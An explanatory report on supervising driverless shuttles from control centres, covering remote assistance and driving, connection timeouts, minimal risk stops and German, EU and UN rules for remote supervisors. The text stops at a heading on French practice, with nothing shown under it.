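# Remote operation of automated shuttles and people movers: intervention, security of the link, and loss of connection

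## How a driverless shuttle is supervised from a control centre

Automated shuttles are small electric buses that drive themselves on short, fixed routes, such as across a hospital campus, from a station to a business park, or around an airport. Automated people movers do much the same job on their own track, most familiarly between airport terminals. Neither has a driver on board, so a person in a control centre, called the remote operator, watches the vehicles over a data connection and steps in when one of them cannot go on. The on-board hardware and software that do the ordinary driving are called the automated driving system.

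For most of their short history, automated shuttles have carried a safety driver who could take over at once, and operators have been slow to do without one. The French manufacturer EasyMile removed the safety driver in 2021 on a 600-metre route at a medical campus in Toulouse. The shuttle shared the route with cyclists, pedestrians, cars and buses, according to ITS International's *EasyMile shuttle goes fully driverless*. By early May 2026, Norway's road authority had cleared a larger vehicle, Karsan's e-ATAK bus, to run without a safety driver in Stavanger after a little over three years on the same route. Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) presents this as a European first, which is true only if the Toulouse shuttle does not count as a bus. By September, two shuttles at Zurich Airport had followed, as Borrás (2026) reported in *Zürich Airport deploys L4 autonomous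 shuttle*. The economic case depends on one person supervising several vehicles. The trade site Sustainable Bus describes a project on a private site that planned to put three shuttles under a single remote supervisor, who could also speak with the passengers.

Manufacturers design each driverless shuttle to operate only in certain conditions of road, speed, weather and traffic, which together form its operational design domain. Inside the domain, the shuttle drives itself and, if something fails, stops without human help. Engineers call this Level 4 automation. Some limits of the domain are unexpected. When snow ploughs leave a bank along the kerb, EasyMile's EZ10 shuttle reacts to the snow as an obstacle and stops, according to UST's *EasyMile EZ10 autonomous shuttle*. A human driver would move over a little. The manufacturer accepts such needless stops because driving on when something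 really is in the way is far worse.

### A van in the way

*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) sets out, step by step, what should happen when, for example, a delivery van has parked in the shuttle's lane and the only way past is over a solid centre line. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, who worked at the Technical University of Munich and EasyMile, drew the sequence from the literature and from meetings of practitioners. It has not yet been tested in real operation.

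At the start of the day, a field operator unplugs the shuttle and checks that it is roadworthy. A remote operator then connects to it, switches on the automated driving system, gives it permission to set off, watches for a while and disconnects. After that, only a fleet manager monitors the shuttle, along with the rest of the fleet, using position and status data.

The planning software finds no valid path past the van, so the shuttle stops behind it. An automatic request goes to the remote operator, who checks the scene on video. If the van has since left, the operator only has to release the shuttle. In this scheme the shuttle does not set off again without that release, even on a clear road, though Wolf and colleagues expect later vehicles to restart after some stops without help.

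If a double-parked van is still blocking the shuttle, the operator has to direct the shuttle around it. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) uses a double-parked vehicle as its example of failed path planning and describes two methods for handling it. With waypoint guidance, the operator marks points around the van, and the vehicle checks the path, works out its own steering and speed, and drives. With collaborative planning, the software proposes several paths and the operator picks one. Waypoint guidance takes longer than collaborative planning and often makes the vehicle stop and start.

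The shuttle then pulls out past the van while the operator watches, because crossing the solid line takes it briefly outside its design domain. Once back in its lane, the shuttle continues on its own and the operator disconnects. If the shuttle rejects every path, or the network is too poor to send one, the shuttle stays where it is until a field operator drives it away manually.

The vehicle's own check makes this tolerable. The operator judges the street from compressed pictures that are a fraction of a second old, and a cyclist may appear from behind the van just after the release. The onboard sensors detect the cyclist without relying on a network.

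### What the operator can do, and what remains without a connection

The person at the desk may be doing one of three rather different jobs.

Remote monitoring means watching the vehicle's state and surroundings without influencing its driving. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide automated vehicles past road works, describes it as a one-sided stream of information from vehicle to operator. If that stream stops, the shuttle can still drive because its driving does not depend on it. However, the passengers lose contact with the control centre, and a service may decide to stop the shuttle for that reason alone.

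Releasing a path around the van is remote assistance, in which the operator gives information or permission and the vehicle checks it and carries out the manoeuvre itself. In *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a British study of how to remove the safety driver from the vehicle, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) argue that assistance should never be time-critical or safety-critical. Assisting a shuttle stopped behind a van meets that condition, because the shuttle keeps waiting if the connection drops before a path arrives.

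Losing the connection is riskier when the shuttle is halfway round a van. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public*, point out that an operator may have told the vehicle to proceed through an area where it had detected an object. Outside its design domain, the vehicle can no longer avoid collisions reliably, so Shi and colleagues require the operator to watch continuously. A lost connection removes that safeguard mid-manoeuvre. Inside the domain, the vehicle can finish the manoeuvre alone.

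In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates directly. If the connection fails, nobody is driving and the vehicle must rely on its onboard systems. An automated driving system can take over if the location is within its design domain, but operators often drive remotely because it is not. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, give the example of a construction site that the automated system cannot handle. The operator guides the vehicle in, the signal degrades, and nothing defines what the vehicle does next. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can bring itself to an acceptable stop without the operator. Adding a second mobile network is a weaker solution because the vehicle's manufacturer controls neither the masts nor the number of other people using them. The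 ISO standard for remote support of slow vehicles on fixed routes allows remote driving only under very limited conditions, according to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body.

Shi and colleagues distinguish assisting from driving by where the vehicle processes the operator's input. The operator is assisting if the input enters the perception or planning software, and driving if it goes straight to the steering and brake controllers. The equipment in the control room is therefore a poor guide to the operator's role. An operator who turned a steering wheel merely to indicate that a dark patch on the road is a shadow would still be assisting. The role that German law calls technical supervision also fits the definition of assistance, because the vehicle must verify each manoeuvre.

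The terms for remote operation are not yet settled. BSI's guide to remote operation treats monitoring as a separate class, while Shi and colleagues include it in the other two, arguing that nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for. The remote stop button does not fit neatly into any of these classes, and Wolf and colleagues give it a separate name, remote intervention.

### From the camera to the desk

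Cameras and laser scanners send data to the on-board computer, which drives the vehicle and compresses video for the operator. A modem sends the video over the mobile network to the back end, the servers through which vehicles and the control centre exchange data. The servers pass the video to the operator's screens and send the operator's instructions back to the vehicle by the same route.

Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg built a remote-driving system of this kind with an electric car and an ordinary 5G phone as the modem (*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, 2025). An event in front of the camera took 202 milliseconds on average to appear on the operator's screen, with individual readings from about 150 to over 300. The researchers put the measurement error at around 50 milliseconds. A command and its acknowledgement made the round trip in only 47 milliseconds,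 so the network accounts for a modest part of the delay. Most of it probably comes from capturing, compressing and displaying the video.

A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h covers 1.7 metres during a 202-millisecond delay. This hardly matters when an operator is approving a path for a stationary shuttle. Testouri and colleagues considered their system safe for remote driving only below 20 km/h.

Capacity is a second constraint, because a shuttle sends far more data than it receives, while most people on mobile networks do the opposite. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) reports average speeds of 527 megabits per second to the vehicle and 78 from it on one commercial 5G network in Minneapolis. Sending the data from four cameras and one laser scanner would take 309 megabits per second, so the operator works from less information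 than the vehicle has. On a drive with many turns, needless switching back and forth between radio cells raised the delay of individual frames by up to 85%, and one late frame tended to delay those after it.

A frozen video feed is more dangerous than a delayed one, because a still image of an empty street looks the same as a live view of one. *AVD* (2026) describes a design for a remotely controlled wheelchair in which an onboard controller checks the age of the video frames and blocks remote control when the front camera's feed is out of date. Commands carry sequence numbers so the wheelchair can recognise an old one that arrives late. Both measures would suit a shuttle.

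Parts of the connection can also fail separately. *Vehicle – remote station connection*, a requirement from VALU3S, a European research project on testing automated systems, includes a test case in which commands and keep-alive messages arrive normally but no video does. The expected result is that the connection stays open. That is reasonable for the connection, but the video needs a separate check because the operator can still send commands to the vehicle without seeing where it is going.

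Full loss of connection, when nothing arrives in either direction, is easier to recognise than a false command, which arrives over a working connection. A false command may come from an intruder, a fault in the back end or an operator who picked the wrong vehicle. Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate*, a module of open-source driving software, offers a partial defence on board by selecting one of several command sources and capping speed, acceleration and steering at fixed limits. These limits catch extreme values but allow an order to roll into a junction at walking pace. Stopping such an order requires proof of who sent it and a vehicle that checks the road before obeying.

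### Heartbeat and timeout

To detect a lost connection, one side sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals, and the other side runs a timer. *HALO* (2025), which describes the safety architecture of an autonomous racing car, gives the simplest form of this check, in which the vehicle is stopped if the time since the last heartbeat arrived exceeds a threshold. If the heartbeats are numbered in sequence, the receiver can also count how many went missing.

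The timer that stops a shuttle when it loses its connection has to be on the vehicle. During the trials described in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024), a robot went out of radio range just before the stop command reached it, and its motor controller kept executing the previous command. The researchers then added a timer to the motor controller that cut the motors after one second without a signal.

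If heartbeats are sent every *T* seconds and the alarm goes off *τ* seconds after the last arrival, the vehicle detects a lost connection *τ* − *T* to *τ* seconds after the link breaks, assuming steady transit times. To tolerate *k* lost heartbeats in a row, *τ* must exceed (*k* + 1)*T*, plus a margin for late arrivals. A shorter timeout reduces the distance the vehicle travels with nobody in control but makes unnecessary stops more likely.

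Silence on a link does not show whether the other side has failed or is merely slow, as Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026) note of computer networks in general in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*. Mobile networks routinely fall silent. *What Is the Cost of a Handover Interruption?* (2026) records a gap of 377 milliseconds during one regular change of radio cell on a test bench for aircraft communications. VALU3S closes the connection after 500 milliseconds without a heartbeat. With a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds, a 377-millisecond gap can block four in a row, and the silence then lasts the full 500. Under a stricter rule in VALU3S's *Driving commands gap*, a remotely driven vehicle stops when commands are more than 150 milliseconds apart. A gap like the one on the test bench would always trigger that stop, so a shuttle that crossed the same cell boundary on each lap could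 stop there every time.

Waiting also increases the distance a shuttle travels before it brakes. At 18 km/h, or 5 metres a second, it covers 0.75 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.5 metres in 500. That distance matters in remote driving, but a shuttle standing behind a van can wait many seconds for its operator without harm, so a single timeout for all three jobs makes little sense.

Some detectors adjust the timeout to recent network behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared 13 methods on computer-network traffic and found that none was best overall. When detection had to happen within half a second, a method that uses both the last few delays and a longer history of delays did best in 12 of 16 comparisons. A vehicle can also react in stages. The wheelchair in *AVD* would put its drive in neutral after 500 milliseconds and brake only after 1,500. A shuttle that eased off before braking would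 avoid jolting standing passengers at every short gap in the connection, but it would roll further after a real failure.

### Where the vehicle stops

The stop behind the van is called a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state in which the risk to passengers and other road users is as low as the situation allows. The driving that leads to it is a minimal risk manoeuvre. Wolf and colleagues assume that the vehicle always reaches such a state safely. Brettin and colleagues dispute this, because the lowest available risk may still be unacceptable, and a vehicle that brakes without analysing its surroundings has not minimised the risk.

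The most obvious danger comes from traffic behind the vehicle. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) notes that when a lost connection triggers sudden braking, the driver behind cannot anticipate it and the remote operator can no longer prevent it. The Norwegian transport research institute TØI filmed shuttle trials from the roadside and saw shuttles stop abruptly and unexpectedly, and other road users overtake dangerously.

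In other places, where the shuttle stops matters more than how it brakes. A shuttle stopped in a junction blocks cross traffic, including ambulances. On a level crossing, it stands in the path of a train that may need hundreds of metres to stop. In a tunnel, passengers have few ways to escape smoke, and the radio signal may be weak. A shuttle that stops because it has lost its connection tends to stop where there is no signal, so the operator can do little to help. People movers avoid some of these problems because they have no road traffic behind them, but a stop between stations can leave passengers on a viaduct with no easy way down.

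If a passenger collapses on board, the vehicle needs to reach a place where an ambulance crew can get in. Wolf and colleagues assign the fleet manager to answer the emergency call, alert the rescue services and, in an evacuation, open the doors, all over the same connection.

Anyone who wants to run shuttles without staff on board has to decide which situations a human must handle and which the vehicle can resolve or wait out. They also have to decide who may intervene, with what training and authority, and how the vehicle verifies that an instruction comes from that person. Finally, they have to work out how to keep the connection usable along the whole route, including where the signal is poor, and what the vehicle should do at each point of the route if the connection still fails.

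## Germany's rules for supervising vehicles without a driver

Germany settled many of these matters in law before it had any driverless services. In 2021, parliament added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act, which allow Level 4 vehicles on public roads inside approved operating areas. The transport ministry's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV; Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022) added the technical detail. The ordinance's current wording dates from May 2026.

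In the bill that became the act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), the federal government gave self-driving shuttle buses as its example and called them "people movers". People movers in the English sense, which run on their own track at an airport, fall outside the act because it covers only public road space.

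Two authorities have to give approval before a shuttle can start operating. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal motor transport authority, examines the vehicle and grants the manufacturer an operating permit. The company that runs the shuttle, legally its "keeper", then chooses the streets and applies for approval of the operating area, usually to a state authority. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the radio equipment is good enough, and the keeper has to show that it works on those streets.

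As of April 2026, nobody had tried remote supervision under these rules in everyday service. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt confirmed on 27 April that no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating permit, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a survey of the law by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste). About 15 bus and shuttle projects were running as trials, but a trial permit for driverless functions requires a supervisor who is physically present.

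### When the link breaks

The central rule on the connection, section 1e(2) no. 10 of the act, requires the vehicle to maintain radio links, above all to its supervisor, that are sufficiently stable and protected against unauthorised interference. If the link breaks or someone gains access to it without permission, the vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition.

The government's bill required only "sufficiently secure" links, so it was unclear whether a connection that was safe from hacking but often dropped out would qualify. The enacted law also requires the links to be stable. Both versions leave it to the vehicle to stop itself if the link fails, because a remote supervisor could no longer command it to stop.

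Neither the act nor the ordinance defines how long an interruption must last before the link counts as broken, so the manufacturer chooses the timeout. The vehicle has to record transmission delay and available bandwidth on certain occasions, such as when the supervisor intervenes, but the ordinance sets no limit for either.

A vehicle that loses its link does not have to brake hard. The act defines the minimal risk condition as a standstill at the safest possible place, with hazard lights on, that gives passengers and other people the greatest possible safety in the traffic at the time. The bill's definition had left out the passengers. In its explanation of the bill, the federal government wrote that the reaction should match the severity of the fault, so that the vehicle would stop at the next opportunity instead of making an emergency stop.

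A shuttle that has lost its connection but is otherwise sound could therefore drive on to the next lay-by, and it should be able to, because the act requires it to manage its operating area without constant supervision. This is a sensible way to deal with the danger from traffic behind. It is less clear how far the shuttle may go. The safest place could be 50 metres away or on the far side of a junction, and until the shuttle gets there, only its passengers can stop it. The bill had given the power to deactivate the driving function only to the supervisor, but parliament extended it to passengers.

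A shuttle with standing or unbelted passengers has to brake gently. Annex 1 of the ordinance limits the acceleration of such a vehicle to 2.4 m/s² on level ground in normal operation. The limit can be higher where verifiable circumstances justify it, for example when everyone on board is seated and belted. In its rules for responding to a car that cuts in, the ordinance also assumes braking at 2.4 m/s² for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, and at 6 m/s² for other driverless vehicles.

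The difference is large. At a steady 2.4 m/s², a shuttle needs 5.2 metres to stop from 18 km/h and 14.5 metres from 30 km/h. At 6 m/s², it would need 2.1 and 5.8 metres. For the car that cuts in, the ordinance lists the shortest time to collision at which the vehicle must still avoid a crash. The listed values fit the formula

*t* = *t*ᵣ + *τ*/2 + *v*/(2*a*),

where *t*ᵣ is a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, *τ* is the time the brakes take to build up (0.12 seconds for the gentle case, 0.3 for the other), *v* is the closing speed and *a* is the deceleration. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, this gives 2.47 seconds for a shuttle with standing passengers and 1.18 seconds for other vehicles. If the car cuts in later than that, the shuttle must still brake to soften the impact, while weighing the danger that braking poses to its own passengers.

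The limit also makes the choice of timeout matter less. At 18 km/h, cutting the timeout from half a second to 150 milliseconds would shorten the stopping distance by less than two metres, while braking alone takes 5.2 metres.

### Keeping intruders out

No. 16 of Annex 1 requires the manufacturer to encrypt the radio links to the state of the art, using open and established standards. The ordinance gives the example of TLS 1.3, a protocol that also protects many websites. A separate provision requires the integrity, authenticity and availability of the data. The wider security requirements come from UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity.

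This kind of encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering messages in transit, and certificates let the vehicle check which server it is connected to. These measures do little against someone who has taken over a supervisor's account, because that person's commands arrive encrypted from the right server. The duty to stop after unauthorised access helps only if the vehicle or the back end detects it.

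The act's requirement that a shuttle stop when the connection is lost also makes the service easy to halt, because someone who cannot send the shuttle a valid command can still jam its radio. Stopping is probably still the right choice for a vehicle with passengers on board and no driver.

### The supervisor is a person

The act gives the supervising role to a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it. The role exists largely because of international road traffic law. The government relied on 2018 recommendations from a United Nations working party, which allow a vehicle to drive itself if a person can deactivate it, either from inside or from any distance outside.

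A company cannot be the supervisor. In its explanation, the federal government argued that a company's internal organisation might interfere with the supervisor's duties. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly but must be ready whenever it requests help, and may oversee several vehicles as long as the duties for each one can still be met. The government did not specify a maximum number.

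The bill set out the supervisor's duties. The supervisor must release a manoeuvre when the vehicle indicates that this is needed and supplies enough data to judge the situation. The supervisor must deactivate the vehicle at once when it indicates that this is necessary, assess its reports about its own condition, and contact the passengers immediately whenever it enters a minimal risk condition.

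A supervisor who neglects these duties can be personally liable for the damage, but only if the claimant shows fault. The keeper is liable without fault, and the keeper's insurer pays, so an injured cyclist does not have to find out who was supervising the vehicle.

### Past the van, by the book

Suppose again that a delivery van is blocking the lane and the shuttle can pass only by crossing a solid line. The act requires the shuttle to stop in a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. Annex 1 no. 14.1 then governs how it resumes driving.

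The driving software may propose manoeuvres to the supervisor, along with enough data to assess the scene. The supervisor looks at the data and approves a manoeuvre. Alternatively, the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre, which the software must validate. These two methods roughly match the collaborative planning and waypoint guidance that Brecht and colleagues compared.

In both cases, the vehicle must not carry out the manoeuvre if it would endanger other road users or bystanders. The automated driving system decides this from the traffic around it at the time, even after a human has given permission. Under section 1e(2) no. 5, a vehicle that rejects a specified manoeuvre returns to a minimal risk condition. The ordinance gives the supervisor no way to override the vehicle's decision from the control centre.

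The vehicle can veto a manoeuvre that is dangerous, but the veto rule does not mention legality. A veto on legal grounds could hardly work, since the shuttle has stopped because every way forward breaks a rule. This leaves open whether the supervisor's release makes it lawful to cross the line. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, complains in its proposals *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the traffic code contains no specific rule putting the supervisor or the driving system on the same footing as a human driver. An operator would want that settled before its staff release such manoeuvres several times a day.

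### What the veto catches and what it misses

The veto is most clearly needed when a cyclist appears from behind the van just after the release. The same check also protects against false commands, such as an order to roll into a junction at walking pace, which Autoware's fixed limits would allow. A vehicle that complies with the German rules should reject that order, whoever sent it, if it detects the cross traffic.

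The veto works only if the vehicle perceives the hazard, and a vehicle often requests help because its perception or planning has reached a limit. If the software has failed to recognise a person lying on the road, it will also approve a path over them. The supervisor may spot the person on video, so the two checks complement each other. But both are weakest in fog, in the dark or with a dirty lens, when the cameras give the vehicle and the supervisor poor images.

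The shuttle also gets stuck when it mistakes something harmless, such as a plastic sheet, for a solid object. The supervisor can see the mistake but cannot make the shuttle drive on, so someone has to go and remove the sheet or move the shuttle by hand.

The veto also covers only manoeuvres that endanger people, so a vehicle would not refuse an order to pull forward and wait in front of a fire station, which harms nobody at that moment. The veto does not apply to an order to stop either. The act requires that the supervisor can deactivate the vehicle at any time, and the vehicle then goes into a minimal risk condition without checking whether the order makes sense. An intruder with a supervisor's access could therefore stop every shuttle that the supervisor looks after without any vehicle breaking the rules.

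### Starting again after a stop

Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must find out what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and document the result. This presumably takes a moment for the van, but it takes longer when the shuttle has stopped for no visible reason.

The rules are stricter when the vehicle has a defect. With its hazard lights flashing, it must slow to walking pace and continue at that speed to its stopping place. At 5 km/h, it takes 72 seconds to reach a lay-by 100 metres away, and traffic builds up behind it. After that, the supervisor must drive it manually until the defect has been permanently repaired.

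For manual driving, Annex 1 no. 4 requires controls that a person can use at the vehicle, not from the control centre. If these controls limit the vehicle to walking pace, the person may stand outside with a remote control, no more than 6 metres away in a straight line, and the manufacturer must enforce that distance by technical means. At this distance, the person can see the shuttle and its surroundings without a camera. If the controls allow higher speeds, the vehicle must have a driver's seat. Steering from a control centre was not allowed until a separate ordinance in 2025.

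Under these rules, it matters whether a lost connection counts as a defect in the vehicle. A broken modem on the roof probably counts, but a gap in mobile coverage probably does not, since the vehicle is working as designed. The shuttle could therefore drive to a stop at normal speed after losing coverage, but would be held to walking pace if the modem failed. The two faults can look identical from on board in the first few seconds, so a cautious manufacturer would make the modem report its own condition separately from the state of the network.

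If the stopped vehicle endangers safety or the smooth flow of traffic, somebody has to remove it from the road immediately. The inquiry comes afterwards, using the stored driving data. Bitkom considers this excessive and proposes applying the rules for ordinary broken-down vehicles, which may stay on the road if parked properly and safely. The objection has some merit where a shuttle has reached a parking bay. It is weaker for a shuttle in a traffic lane, which almost always obstructs traffic and has no driver to put out a warning triangle.

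### A shuttle with no signal

Under these rules, a shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals that loses its connection must stay where it is until the connection returns or staff arrive, even if the road is clear. Section 1e(2) no. 10 requires it to stop. Annex 1 no. 2 allows a vehicle without conventional controls to leave the minimal risk condition only if the supervisor initiates this, which the supervisor cannot do without a connection.

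Losing the connection for half a second can keep a shuttle at the roadside for minutes. If the manufacturer has set a strict timeout, a routine change of radio cell could put the shuttle into a minimal risk condition. The supervisor then has to investigate the event, document it and release the shuttle, even though the link returns before the shuttle has stopped.

A longer timeout is the easy remedy and adds little danger while the shuttle is driving itself, but nobody in the control centre can deactivate the shuttle while the connection is lost. Section 8 of the ordinance requires the keeper to prove that deactivation and release are possible "at all times" in the operating area. Under section 10, the authority must revoke its approval if that is no longer assured.

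Bitkom objects that brief interruptions are unavoidable even in a robust system, for example when a vehicle switches to another network. It fears that an authority could suspend or revoke an approval over a temporary network failure. It proposes clarifying that "at all times" means continuous performance with suitable redundancy and fallbacks.

The fear seems exaggerated for a single dropout. No. 10 of the act specifies what the vehicle does when the link breaks, which would be pointless if lawmakers expected links never to break. But if the signal disappears at the same bend on every lap, an authority could fairly conclude that the supervisor cannot release a manoeuvre when one is needed, and section 10 would then leave it no discretion. The clarification would still help, because operators need to know before buying vehicles whether a coverage map with a few gaps will be accepted.

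A long outage is worse for the passengers because the supervisor usually contacts them over the connection that has failed. The bill requires the supervisor to contact them immediately when the shuttle enters a minimal risk condition. If the shuttle is also blocking traffic, the duty to remove it immediately applies, so staff have to set off at once. How soon they arrive depends on where the operator has stationed them.

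The ordinance requires an extended check of every vehicle each day before service, including a short test drive, so the operator will have some staff nearby in any case. The person who does the check could also recover a stranded shuttle later in the day, provided they have the training and driving licence required for manual driving.

Requiring a human to release the shuttle before it restarts makes sense after an intrusion, because a shuttle that set off as soon as its link looked normal could still be under the intruder's control. The case is weaker after an ordinary network failure, which changes nothing about the vehicle or the road. Yet Annex 1 no. 2 bars any shuttle without conventional controls from restarting unaided, whatever caused the stop, although Wolf and colleagues expect later vehicles to do so. Oddly, the restriction does not cover a converted minibus that has kept its steering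 wheel, even though the wheel does not make a restart any safer when nobody is behind it.

Under the present rules, the best an operator can do is choose where the shuttle stops. The act calls for the safest possible place, and a place is safer if it has a reliable signal, room for an ambulance and no traffic coming from behind. A shuttle with a map of such places could drive to the nearest one when its link fails. The coverage survey is therefore part of the safety planning as well as the application for approval.

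### Who may sit at the desk

Section 14 of the ordinance requires the supervisor to have a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. Supervisors must also have completed the manufacturer's training for the vehicle and hold a driving licence for its class. They have to submit a certificate of conduct and extracts from the driver registers, and they may not have more than three penalty points.

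Bitkom argues that a general academic degree is no evidence that someone can work safely with a particular driving system. In its view, the degree requirement shuts out capable staff and burdens operators without measurably improving safety. Bitkom also wants companies to be able to hold the supervisor's role, as in the British model, and assign its tasks to different employees. Talking to passengers, for instance, takes different skills from releasing manoeuvres.

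Section 14 is less rigid than the criticism suggests, though the criticism is partly right. With the keeper's consent, the supervisor may use assistants without a degree if they have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and the training ends with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Assistants with the right driving licence may release manoeuvres. A control room could therefore have one engineer and several former bus drivers, although the ordinance does not specify how many assistants one supervisor may direct.

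The government explains the natural-person rule in terms of responsibility, which does not settle whether that person should be an engineer. The best argument for requiring a degree is that the supervisor has to judge the vehicle's reports on its own condition, decide whether a stop was necessary and use an operating manual that deals with faults. This is closer to a maintenance engineer's work than to driving. Approving a path around a van draws on experience of traffic, which an engineering degree does not provide. Since one supervisor does both jobs, the ordinance requires the person in charge to have the engineering qualification and the assistants to have practical experience.

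Bitkom's proposal to let a company fill the role has a practical advantage, because a service that runs from five in the morning until midnight needs more than one person. Naming an individual for each shift would also cover those hours, and would make it clear who had to act. The government's concern about internal organisation is also reasonable. If one team handles alarms, another handles passengers and a third dispatches staff, a stranded shuttle can end up with no team taking responsibility for it.

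Like Bitkom, companies in a 2024 study by a Fraunhofer institute found the requirements for supervisors and maintenance staff too high, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. In 2025, however, the association of German transport companies, whose members would run the shuttles, considered regular driverless service possible in principle under the existing law and saw a need for changes only in the details. After the amendment of May 2026, the ordinance still contained the degree requirement, the natural-person rule, the words "at all times" and the duty of immediate removal.

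Staff qualifications are only one reason for the slow start. In *AustriaTech's Guideline for operational area approval in Germany published* (2024), the Austrian mobility agency attributed the lack of any approved area for regular service mainly to the complexity of a procedure that nobody had been through before. That year, the German transport ministry published a guide with a standard application form and a catalogue of criteria. The guide is only recommended, and Bitkom wants it to be binding on the state authorities.

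### The European and international rules

EU Regulation 2022/1426 offers manufacturers a second route to approval, valid throughout the Union. It covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, so it suits shuttles well. As of May 2026, a manufacturer could obtain approval only for a small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. In 2022, the European Commission intended to develop rules for larger series by July 2024.

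Both the European and German rules tend to require the vehicle to be stationary when a person intervenes. If a vehicle also has a driver's seat, the EU regulation allows a change between manual and automated driving only at a standstill. In Germany, the supervisor's release under no. 14.1 also starts with the vehicle stopped. The two systems differ over who examines the route. Germany requires a separate approval of the operating area, for which the keeper has to prove that the supervisor can reach the vehicle. The EU regulation instead requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its area throughout its life. A manufacturer in another country is less likely than a local operator to know where on the route the signal is lost.

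The United Nations has been preparing a regulation on automated driving systems that would apply even more widely. In February 2026, Bitkom described the regulation as still to come and expected it to be based on the absence of unreasonable risk. The German ordinance is stricter as written, because a vehicle may receive its permit only if its operation neither impairs the safety and smooth flow of traffic nor endangers anyone's life or health. If that condition is read literally, a shuttle that stops in a traffic lane whenever its link fails could never meet it. Under the international criterion, the manufacturer could argue that such stops are rare and short enough to accept. To support that claim, it would need figures on how often the connection fails.

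## Which situations need a remote operator: the German and French studies

German law requires the supervisor to respond when a vehicle requests help, but it does not list the situations that will lead to a request. Anyone planning a shuttle service needs such a list early, because it determines the operators' equipment, selection and training. At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Kettwich, Schrank and colleagues compiled one for public transport in *A Helping Human Hand* (2022). There were hardly any remote operators at the time, so they studied people in related jobs.

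The researchers observed and interviewed staff in public transport control centres in Hamburg and Braunschweig, who already handle disruptions remotely. They also interviewed three operators who rode on automated shuttles in Hamburg, and reviewed video of shuttles in La Rochelle and Trikala, noting incidents with pedestrians, cyclists, other vehicles and infrastructure such as traffic lights.

The catalogue contains 74 scenarios, each written as a cause, an event and a consequence. In one, a double-parked van blocks the lane, and the journey stalls until the operator has assessed the scene and intervened. The catalogue also records who is involved in each scenario and whether it suits remote assistance, remote driving or both.

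The scenarios form 15 use cases in eight clusters. Five clusters cover interactions between the remote operator, the vehicle, its passengers, the infrastructure and outsiders such as the police. The other three cover the surrounding conditions, technical malfunctions and the state of the remote operator, whose tiredness can also delay a shuttle.

Kettwich and colleagues left the measures needed to resolve each event to later research, but they do describe how an operator would handle a double-parked vehicle. Their sequence differs from that of Wolf and colleagues mainly when the shuttle cannot get past. The operator calls the police or another authority to clear the road and warns the passengers of the delay, whereas Wolf and colleagues have a field operator drive the shuttle away. Calling the police makes more sense if the parked vehicle is also blocking other traffic. For this case alone,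 the operator's desk needs live video, a voice link to the cabin, a tool for choosing paths and a telephone.

DLR built a workstation based on these scenarios and had public transport staff try it. The catalogue is less useful for deciding how many people to employ, because it does not rate how often each event occurs or how serious it is.

### What people on the site know

For *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026) asked 13 local staff at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham what could go wrong on a planned shuttle route. The group included bus drivers, marshals, traffic safety staff and event managers, all with at least three years' experience there. They wrote incidents on sticky notes and placed them on a map, producing 105 scenarios in two sessions of about an hour each.

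Experienced staff know about dangers that don't appear in accident data because someone prevents the accident each time. They described a stag jumping over a fence, rolls of carpet lying in the road and a forklift driving against the traffic. Medojevic and colleagues then sorted the scenarios by whether the vehicle would have difficulty perceiving the situation, manoeuvring through it or deciding what to do. Only 18 scenarios involved one of these difficulties, while 59 involved two and 28 involved all three. The most common combination, with 42 cases, was perception and manoeuvring, typically because of an object in the vehicle's path.

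The interviews also revealed a source of disruption that was missing from earlier catalogues. The researchers call it local control. The venue's staff change the direction of traffic, close roads and send cars through car parks to make room for a longer queue. They may also suspend all transport when a member of the royal family arrives at the neighbouring airport. A shuttle's cameras cannot detect the reason for such an order, but the staff can telephone the shuttle's control centre. Airports and hospital campuses probably need a similar arrangement.

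A remote operator cannot help with the stag, because the shuttle must brake before the operator has understood the picture. The operator does have time to help with the carpet, which is still there after the shuttle has stopped. Some faults cannot be fixed remotely even when the vehicle is stationary. Brecht and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,629 cases in which test cars in California dropped out of automated driving. In 272 of them, the cause was a failed actuator or a software component, which they class as problems an operator cannot solve remotely, and a shuttle whose brakes have failed likewise needs a mechanic.

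### Which tasks France treats as intervention

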